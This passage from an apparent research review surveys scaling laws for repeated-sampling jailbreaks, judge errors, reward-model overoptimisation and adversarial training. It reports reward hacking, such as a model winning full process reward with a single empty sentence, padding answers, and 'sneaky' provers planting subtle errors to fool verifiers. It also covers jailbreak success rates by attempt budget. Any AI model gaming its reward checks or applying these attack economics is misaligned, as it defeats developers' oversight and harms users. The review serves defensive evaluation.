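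The Beta distribution can also fit the measured data badly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted one together with a share of requests that never break. The fitted curve gave 55% success at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67%. The fit was poor because some requests broke on nearly every attempt while a long tail of others broke rarely. Because the curve missed the data it was fitted to, the paper drew no conclusions from it about larger budgets.

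### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to exponential growth. They sampled repeatedly from several models, with and without an adversarial string added to the prompt. Without the string, failure fell as a power law. With it, failure on weaker models fell much faster, according to this formula:

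failure after N attempts ≈ C × N⁻ᵛ × exp(−μN)

The exponent v corresponds to α, and C is a constant. The new quantity, μ, depends on the hardest request in the population. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of breaking, μ is above zero and the exponential eventually dominates. For example, if the hardest request breaks on average once in 100 attempts, the exponential factor is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

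Halder and colleagues attribute the change to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Attack success against Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from the power law, while success against GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, still followed it. If this explanation is right, repeated attempts against a weak model raise the attacker's success much more than the power law would suggest.

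*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the exponential. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which each request has a barrier and each random variation adds a further barrier of random height. The effective barrier of a request is −log(p), so p falls exponentially as the barrier rises. In the paper's data, effective barriers follow a bell curve, so p has a log-normal distribution. This distribution has fewer requests very close to p = 0 than any Beta distribution. The failure rate therefore falls faster than any fixed power law, and the exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N.

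His measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the drift. He applied random noise to the model's internal representation of 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent at successive points along the curve.

| Attempts | Local exponent | Fall in unbroken requests if attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 29% |
| 300 | 0.63 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 46% |

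With a second, stricter judge, the exponents were lower but also rose, from 0.13 to 0.65. An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts and assumed a fixed exponent would underestimate what the next several thousand attempts achieve. This would explain why the forecasts by Hughes and Feng and their colleagues tended to be too low.

Biroli also used data on up to 100 variations per request to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, his average error was 0.09 (a factor of about 1.2) on each of two Qwen models, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 (a factor of nearly 2) for the Beta method. He then fitted both curves to a random half of the requests and predicted the survival of the other half, with stricter judges doing the scoring. The error was 0.02 to 0.07 for his curve and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta curve.

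For his forecasts, Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the 10,000-attempt attack he was predicting. The comparison is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that his method could stand in for a long attack while using fewer answers. Feng and colleagues used only 100 answers per request.

Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the number of requests, and a single request's failure rate always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. He tested this explanation by drawing random subsets of his requests. Each subset followed the overall curve until its hardest request dominated the average,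 which happened later in larger subsets. If the whole population had a minimum p, as the exponential formula requires, the crossover should settle at a fixed number of attempts as the list grew.

That test counts against an exponential law in Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle what Halder and colleagues saw, because they used adversarial strings and he used random noise. Their observation that stronger attacks bring on the exponential fits both explanations, since a stronger attack raises the p of the hardest request on the list and so moves the crossover to a smaller N. If an attack raises the lowest p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the crossover moves from about 10,000 attempts to about 100. Repeating their experiment with a much longer list of requests would distinguish between the two explanations.

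The explanation matters for predicting attacks on requests outside the test set. Within the test set, the exponential holds whatever its cause, and an attacker who keeps trying will break the last requests at that rate if the recorded successes are genuine.

### A judge's mistakes accumulate

All these curves depend on the judge that labels answers as harmful. An attack stops at the first answer the judge flags, so even a judge with rare false alarms will eventually flag an answer on almost every request. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of failed attempts, false successes accumulate by the same formula as real ones, with f in place of p. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which most evaluators would consider excellent, produces a false success on 63% of requests after 1,000 failed attempts on each.

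Nguyen and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without changing the wording of the requests. A check for refusal phrases counted success on 100% of the requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language-model judge on 50%. The researchers also read the answers themselves and informally estimated the figure at about 42%. Some answers that passed the refusal-phrase check were incoherent strings of words related to the request.

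Under the stricter judge, none of these requests had succeeded on this model with a single answer, but repetition alone made half of them succeed within 100 answers at an ordinary randomness setting. An evaluator who relied on the check for refusal phrases would conclude that the model had no resistance, and one who tried each request only once would conclude that it was safe.

False alarms also distort the shape of the curve. They give every request an apparent p of at least f, even requests that are truly unbreakable. A minimum p is the condition for the exponential crossover, so an imperfect judge can produce that crossover by itself.

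Biroli found this in his own results. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, his main judge's verdicts gave each of the 400 requests at least 90 successes in 10,000 attempts, and the crossover began at about 100 attempts. He then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, which determine where the crossover begins, he checked 97 answers that only the main judge had flagged and found that 2 were harmful. When he counted a success only if both judges flagged the answer, 39 of the 400 requests had no successes in 10,000 attempts.

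A judge that misses real successes distorts the results less. If it misses half of them at random, it halves every p, and the attacker appears to need twice as many attempts. The stricter judge in Biroli's audit caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged. Its curves therefore overstate the number of attempts an attacker needs, by a factor of about three if the misses are random, but the error does not grow with more attempts.

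Validating a judge for long attacks is difficult. To keep false successes below 1% of requests after 10,000 attempts, the judge may mistake at most about one in a million failed answers for a success. To be 95% confident of that rate, an evaluator would need to see the judge correctly dismiss roughly 3 million answers in a row.

People can instead read everything the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did. This removes the false successes, but the attack has already stopped on those requests and never makes its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues report that this is why their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N, which wrongly suggests a limit to the attack. Resuming the attack whenever a reader rejects a flagged success fixes this error.

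### What the exponent tells a defender

The exponent shows how much an attacker gains by making more attempts. The table shows how many times more attempts an attacker needs to reduce the share of unbroken requests, assuming the exponent stays fixed over that range.

| Exponent | To halve the unbroken share | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
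| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

With an exponent of 0.25, extra attempts achieve little, and the attacker would do better to look for another attack. With an exponent of 2, a modest increase in the budget finishes off most of what remains. Feng and colleagues found that α was often below 1 for the attacks they studied. (They also write that a small α means fast growth in risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

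A defender can use the same numbers to estimate how much a limit on attempts would help. If the limit cuts an attacker's attempts to a tenth, the unbroken share grows tenfold when the exponent is 1, but only about 1.8-fold when it is 0.25. Safety training that halves p on every request has about the same effect as halving the number of attempts allowed, because the outcome depends almost entirely on the product of p and N.

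A low exponent alone does not show that a model is safe. The exponent can also be low because the first attempt succeeds on most requests and fails on only a few, which leaves little for extra attempts to break. The defender also needs the success rate at a stated number of attempts.

After many attempts, the success rate depends mainly on the requests that are hardest to break. Suppose a developer retrains a model and lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 30% to 3% on one request. The chance that the request survives 10 attempts rises from 3% to 74%, but its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts remains practically zero. For the request to withstand 10,000 attempts, p has to be below about 1 in 10,000, which is too small to measure directly with a test of 100 attempts per request.

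Biroli concludes from this that, of two models with the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more is safer against a very large budget, because some of its requests are far harder than average. It is also weaker against a small budget, because others are far easier. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which requests are hard. The curve counts every request equally, so a model that resists 10,000 attempts on minor offences but fails quickly on dangerous ones would have the same exponent as a model that does the reverse.

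An exponent also depends on the particular attack, model, judge and list of requests. All the laws above assume that attempts are independent, so they do not cover attackers who learn from each failure. Even an attacker who only varies requests at random can need fewer attempts by adding another published attack. When Hughes and colleagues did this, the number of attempts needed for 74% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

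## How much optimisation does it take to fool a solution checker or reward model?

An attacker who learns from each failure can get past a verifier that rejects almost all random attempts. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers measure the amount of optimisation in training steps, or by how much the trained model differs from the original.

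### Freezing the verifier and strengthening the attacker

Anil and colleagues studied small prover–verifier games, in which a prover sends a message about each problem and a verifier uses it to decide between "yes" and "no". They trained the verifier to answer correctly and the prover to get a "yes" whatever the truth. High accuracy after this training is weak evidence of robustness, because the verifier may only have learned a "tell", a quirk of this prover's messages that happens to go with false claims and that another prover might not have.

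They therefore froze the verifier and gave the attacker more resources. In one test, they kept training the prover. In another, they used a powerful optimiser to adjust each message directly to maximise the verifier's score for "yes". One of their tasks was to determine the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages, while a verifier that had trained with an always cooperative prover rejected none.

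This test measures the success rate at only one high level of effort, so it doesn't show how much effort an attack needs. The task is also so simple that the verifier can confirm a true claim by looking at the right spot. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that false messages that would fool the verifier may still exist but be hard to find.

### A sneaky prover that needs more steps each round

Kirchner and colleagues hardened their checker of grade-school mathematics by scaling the game up to GPT-4-family language models, and they counted the attacker's training steps. The prover is a single model prompted to play either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. It should write solutions that score highly in both roles, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

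In each hardening round, the verifier trains first, on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains on a separate set of problems, with a role drawn at random each time that tells it to be right or wrong on purpose. If a solution scores above its batch's average, the prover gains a reward equal to the margin when the solution suits the role, and loses that amount when it doesn't. Every solution below the average gets a fixed penalty, so being convincing takes priority over following the role.

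The prover and verifier both start every round from their original weights, and the verifier gets the same amount of training each time. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size (measured by training compute), the sneaky prover in the early rounds eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more steps to do so in each successive round.

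The verifier's improvement might not have been the cause. Both roles share one set of weights, so learning to be helpful could have slowed the prover down in learning to deceive. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers, which only ever tried to fool the verifier, against verifiers from five rounds. They used three different rewards:

- the same reward as in the main experiment;
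- the verifier's score for any wrong solution, and a fixed low reward for any correct one;
- the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct.

Attackers with either of the first two rewards counted as successful if 95% of their solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The attacker rewarded only for its score counted as successful if fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

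All three attacks needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers also took more steps to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack found an exploit within 8,000 steps in any round after the first (round 0). When it was a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4.

The result for the smaller verifier is weaker evidence than the result for the larger one. Kirchner and colleagues chose how many solutions to include from each earlier round by checking, at the smaller size, whether robustness rose from round to round, so the rise at that size is partly a product of the selection. They reused the same proportions at other sizes without tuning them again. They also used a single, fairly easy dataset and no white-box attacks.

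The number of steps does not rise under every training scheme. When they used the second reward in the hardening loop itself, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, and the number rose again only from round 5. They explain that helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style under this reward that a verifier could reject the sneaky ones without learning much about mathematics. This resembles the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues. A very small model could distinguish the two kinds of solution throughout training. With the main reward, the small model could separate them almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last.

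Hardening against the third reward, the score alone, generally raised the number of steps that this attack needed. It made the verifier more robust to the other two attacks only some of the time. (Whether the failure of a repeated attack shows lasting robustness is the subject of a later section.)

The relative size of the verifier and prover also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

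The exploits from later rounds were also subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, but one from round 3 makes a single arithmetic error. It divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so buys four gallons of paint instead of three. In a small pilot study, people under time pressure caught fewer of the later exploits, although the researchers consider the pilot flawed. If the pattern is real, hardening makes exploits harder for an attacker to find but leaves those that a human reviewer is most likely to miss.

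### Measuring effort as distance from the start

The number of training steps depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per step, so it transfers badly between experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. If π(y) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the original probability, then

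KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimised model

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If training removes half of a model's answers, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be an answer's rank by score among all possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

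KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Samples (n) | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Drawing a thousand samples moves the model 5.9 nats, while drawing a million moves it only 12.8. Once the number of samples is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

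Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every answer, but human ratings would have been too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model's scores and tracked the large model's score as the "true" reward.

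The true reward rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, it followed these formulas:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at the start, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo that gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

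Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. However, the formula describes averages, and results for single questions are erratic. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, but scored an answer about a tornado highest among 100.

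Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward peaked further from the initial policy. For an attacker who only samples, the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Lowering β to 0.16 would move the peak to about 47,000 samples, and lowering it to 0.1 would move it to about 200 billion.

Reinforcement learning is far less sensitive to the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. Reaching 25 nats instead of 6.25 takes twice as many steps with reinforcement learning, but over 100 million times as many samples with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needs a larger KL divergence to achieve the same effect, because part of the divergence is unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL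 divergence to compare methods of optimisation. It is a good way to measure optimisation within one method, but it is a poor substitute for compute.

A more capable attacker needed about as much optimisation to fool the reward model. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence with a 6-billion-parameter language model as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Only those two sizes were tested, and neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. The formulas may break down for models that are.

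Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a developer trains a fresh reward model at regular intervals during the run. If α and β stay the same for each new reward model, and the distances add up, then k reward models give

true reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far from the start, and each new reward model allows as much useful optimisation as the one before. They calculated this under simplifying assumptions and did not run the experiment themselves.

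### How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

A developer can also make a reward model more robust by collecting more human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how far this helps. They treat answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, which explains why the gain grows with √KL. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then

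gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Up to constants, performance grows as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can raise the score, but no more information about quality is available to guide it.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gain from up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0% and √M 80.3%, though log M fitted slightly better than √log M when the comparisons contained errors. For larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the comparisons were free of errors.

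The formula implies roughly how much more optimisation the attacker needs when the defender collects more comparisons. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of log M with about 2.7 × M samples, so the number of samples needed to exhaust the data grows in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. It may grow only with the square root of M, because the paper's guarantee of what a developer can achieve is weaker than its upper limit. Extra comparisons help the defender much less against reinforcement learning. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed, then going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 25% to the steps needed to exhaust the data. Neither paper tested this combination, but if it holds, collecting more ordinary comparisons is a weak defence against a long training run.

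### Training a reward model on its own exploits

Comparisons that target a reward model's weaknesses may improve its robustness more than untargeted ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. The attack uses this disagreement as a sign that the answer is bad, so it needs no human labels, but it misses any exploit that fools both reward models.

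They attacked three leading reward models and had people and two language models judge the results. The table gives the share of attacks in which the reward model preferred an answer that the judge rated worse.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
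| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation. The 24% in the table probably reflects the judge more than the target, since an exploit can fool the judge as well. The human figures are based on only 50 examples per method.

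To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 exploits to its training data, each paired with a better answer, and retrained it from scratch. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked, but there may still be exploits that this attack could not find. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits were too alike.

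They then used the hardened reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on a reward model's scores. Training could continue for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, where the score keeps rising while quality falls. With real preference data, it could continue for two to three times as many. The best quality reached during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was more room for error in choosing when to stop.

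The developer used three times as much compute to make the reward model last two to three times as long. Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours of processing on A100 chips, including 192 to train the language model. Each of the two hardening rounds added 192 hours for the attack and 32 to retrain the reward model, bringing the total to 672.

### The training run as the attacker

According to Bukharin and colleagues, the time until reward hacking was the only reliable measure of a reward model's robustness known before their work. It is also the measure closest to how developers use reward models, since the search for exploits is usually a by-product of training on the model's scores.

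That search uses far more compute than most deliberate tests. If an A100 chip performs 100 trillion operations per second in practice, the 192 hours of ordinary training used about 70 million TFLOPs. The highest finite figure that Ehghaghi and colleagues reported for breaking a chatbot's refusals was 494 TFLOPs per prompt, so this modest run used about 140,000 times as much. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, can match the run only by training an attacker.

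The training run has other advantages over an outside attacker. It receives a numerical score for every answer, which guides a search much better than a refusal does, and it has no account that could be suspended. Any exploit it finds becomes part of the model's weights and can appear in the model's answers to any prompt. Even if finding an exploit takes a lot of compute, that does not prevent the attack, because the developer runs the optimisation anyway to improve the model. The useful comparison is between the number of optimisation steps the verifier withstands and the number the developer plans to run.

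Per training step, however, ordinary training is a weaker attack than one designed to fool the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a model against each of three reward models, continuing for three times as long as gave the best quality. Human judges found that the resulting answers fooled the reward models 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for the deliberate attack. A developer can also stop the run, but needs some independent measure of quality to know when. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

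### How soon exploitation begins

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small language model can learn to fool a reward model within 100 training steps. The paper tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. The language model was trained on competition problems with these scores as its only reward. Against a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family, its reward reached the maximum of 1.0 in that time, while its accuracy fell to zero. It had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This earned full reward because the sentence contains no error and the verifier penalises only errors.

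A white-box attack had failed against the same Qwen verifier. Tiwari and colleagues used its weights to optimise up to 100 tokens for insertion into flawed solutions, over 1,000 iterations, but the scores fell. An evaluator who had run only this attack would have judged the verifier safe to use in training. A smaller Skywork verifier failed both tests. The white-box attack raised its average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and reinforcement learning pushed the reward above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

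The collapse may have been so fast partly because the language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could solve hardly any of these problems, so exploits were almost the only way for it to raise its reward. A model that could solve more of them might have improved for a while before the collapse.

Accuracy on a fixed test set also does not predict whether a checker can be fooled by a model trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that check whether a final answer matches the known correct one. Fine-tuning a small checker for this task raised the share of correct answers it recognised, among those a rule-based program had missed, from 49% to 62%. In reinforcement learning, the language model learned to fool the fine-tuned checker, which is known as reward hacking, but did not learn to fool the original. It reached an average of 55.6%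 on six mathematics benchmarks with the fine-tuned checker and 57.3% with the original. Empty characters or garbled text were enough to fool checkers that write out their reasoning. Checkers that give only a verdict were more robust, and one of them showed no reward hacking when the researchers trained a model against it.

In the experiments above, the true reward is either another model's opinion or a simple check of the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program can find the right explanation for each. The researchers trained the model for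 150 steps against the exact verifier and against several deliberately flawed ones.

One flawed verifier rewarded any list of features that sufficed to determine the decision, without penalising unnecessary features. The language model learned to pad its lists, for example by naming eight features where three mattered. The padding distinguished these runs from all the others within the first third of training, or about 50 steps. By the end, the flawed verifier's score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87.

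Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, so its score did not reflect the quality of the explanation. Training barely exploited it, because nearly every answer earned full marks from the start and the algorithm learns only from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. In 137 of the 150 steps there were no such differences. A verifier can therefore survive many training steps because its scores are uninformative rather than because it is robust.

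The table collects the step counts from these experiments.

| Verifier | Model trained against it | When exploitation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (Bukharin and colleagues, simulated preferences) | 8 billion parameters | Quality peaked at about 50 steps |
| The same after two hardening rounds | 8 billion parameters | About three times as many steps |
| Qwen process reward model (Tiwari and colleagues) | 1.5 billion parameters | Within 100 steps |
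| Verifier that ignores padding (Arunkumar and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters | Within about 50 steps |
| Hardened solution checker, a hundredth of the attacker's size (Kirchner and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | Not within 8,000 steps |

A step in one row may involve many times more answers than a step in another, so the table doesn't give a precise ranking of the verifiers. Still, differences in settings alone probably don't explain a gap between 50 steps and more than 8,000. The checker that lasted longest had been trained on exploits and judged easy problems with definite answers, and either could explain why it lasted longer.

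A developer can get some warning before the training run begins. Arunkumar and colleagues showed each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that ignored padding did so 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a language model used as a judge. Training against the language model did no measurable harm. At the same error rate, verifiers that tended to score too high did more damage than those that tended to score too low.

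The test predicts the kind of failure better than how severe it will be. In ten repetitions with different software and models, the verifier that ignored padding lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The damage did depend on how good the language model was at the start. When they gave one model more preliminary training, the damage rose from 0.02, which was within the margin of error, to 0.09. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger model does not exploit a reward model any sooner, but here a more competent model exploited the verifier more. A trial run with a weak model may therefore overstate how much optimisation the verifier can withstand from a stronger one.

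## Who gains when attacker and defender both spend more compute?

The attacker gained in the largest experiment to vary both attacker and defender compute. When the defender of a text classifier doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own compute. This advantage was smaller for larger models, but researchers do not know whether a large enough model would remove it.

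Earlier studies of image classifiers varied only the defender's compute and kept the attack fixed, usually as a standard set of methods that change every pixel very slightly. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy under attack grew only as FLOPs to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the training compute would raise a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 60% to about 61.4%.

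Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predicted that accuracy on the same task would level off near 90%. People also scored about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fitted its original label. The best classifier in the study reached 74% after more than 10²¹ FLOP of training, and the researchers estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. Neither study measured how much compute an attacker would need at each level of defence, so neither can show which side gains when both spend more.

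### An experiment with two budgets

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured both attacker and defender compute, using two families of open language models. The Pythia models, adapted as classifiers, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and their developers had pretrained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were more capable, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

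Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six classification tasks:

- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful;
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

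The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks are close to what a reward model does. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether they answered. An attack counted as successful only if the model had handled the same input correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not count.

All three attacks append a short string to the input. The simplest draws sets of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out. The gradient attack optimises ten tokens, testing 128 candidate strings at each step. The third attack, a beam search, needs no access to the weights. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

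### Size alone is an unreliable defence

Howe and colleagues first attacked classifiers that had no adversarial training. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

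Larger models were consistently harder to attack on the harmful questions. The models in this test, unlike the others in the experiment, had already received safety training from their developers. Howe and colleagues suspect that this explains the pattern, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack. They did not separate the effect of safety training from the other differences between answering questions and classifying text.

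### Success grows smoothly with attack compute

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If p is the attack success rate and C the attacker's compute, the results roughly followed

p/(1 − p) = kCᵃ

The left-hand side is the odds of success. On the right, k reflects how vulnerable the model is to begin with, and a reflects how much the attacker gains from extra compute. When success is rare, p grows roughly as Cᵃ, and once success is common, the failure rate falls roughly as C⁻ᵃ, the same power law that Hughes and colleagues found for random attempts on chatbots.

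Howe and colleagues compared models of different sizes by dividing the attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. By the standard approximation, pretraining takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, which is 1.8 trillion FLOPs per parameter for the Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Each attack step takes more FLOPs against a larger model, but the division cancels this out, so a given number of steps is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. Any remaining difference between sizes comes from how many steps the attack needs.

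The adjustment is less exact for Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues had to estimate its pretraining data, and they used 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for each of the others. As a fraction of pretraining compute, the same number of steps is therefore about 40% smaller for the smallest model than for the others.

Their code also sometimes undercounted FLOPs when an evaluation ran on several chips, which affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia model. To correct this in the plot of attacks on spam classifiers, they scaled up that model's figures so that a given number of steps used the same fraction of pretraining compute as at the other sizes. The correction is reasonable, but the largest model's position on that plot depends partly on this theoretical proportion.

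After the adjustment, larger models were usually harder to attack, and extra compute often helped the attacker less. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, while larger Qwen2.5 models took about as many steps as smaller ones. Measured in FLOPs, however, attacks on larger models always took more compute in both families.

### Larger models need fewer exploits but more compute

In each hardening round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added the resulting adversarial examples to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest ordinary. From the pool, they favoured recent examples and those the classifier handled worst. They increased the attack from 8 gradient steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength would soon have almost stopped working. To keep total compute similar across model sizes, they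 gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest five.

Adversarial training quickly reduced the success rate of the attack used in training. On several tasks, the rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. For a Pythia spam classifier, adversarial training that used only a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of pretraining compute per input.

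Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer exploits, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more FLOPs in total because each round took much more compute. A developer would therefore prefer a large model if exploits are scarce and a small one if compute is limited. When larger models started out more robust, they kept that advantage during training but did not increase it.

### How much more must the attacker spend?

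The horizontal axis of Howe and colleagues' central plot shows the compute spent so far on adversarial training, including the search for exploits. The vertical axis shows the compute per input that the gradient attack needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so on a line with slope s, attack compute grows as defence compute to the power s.

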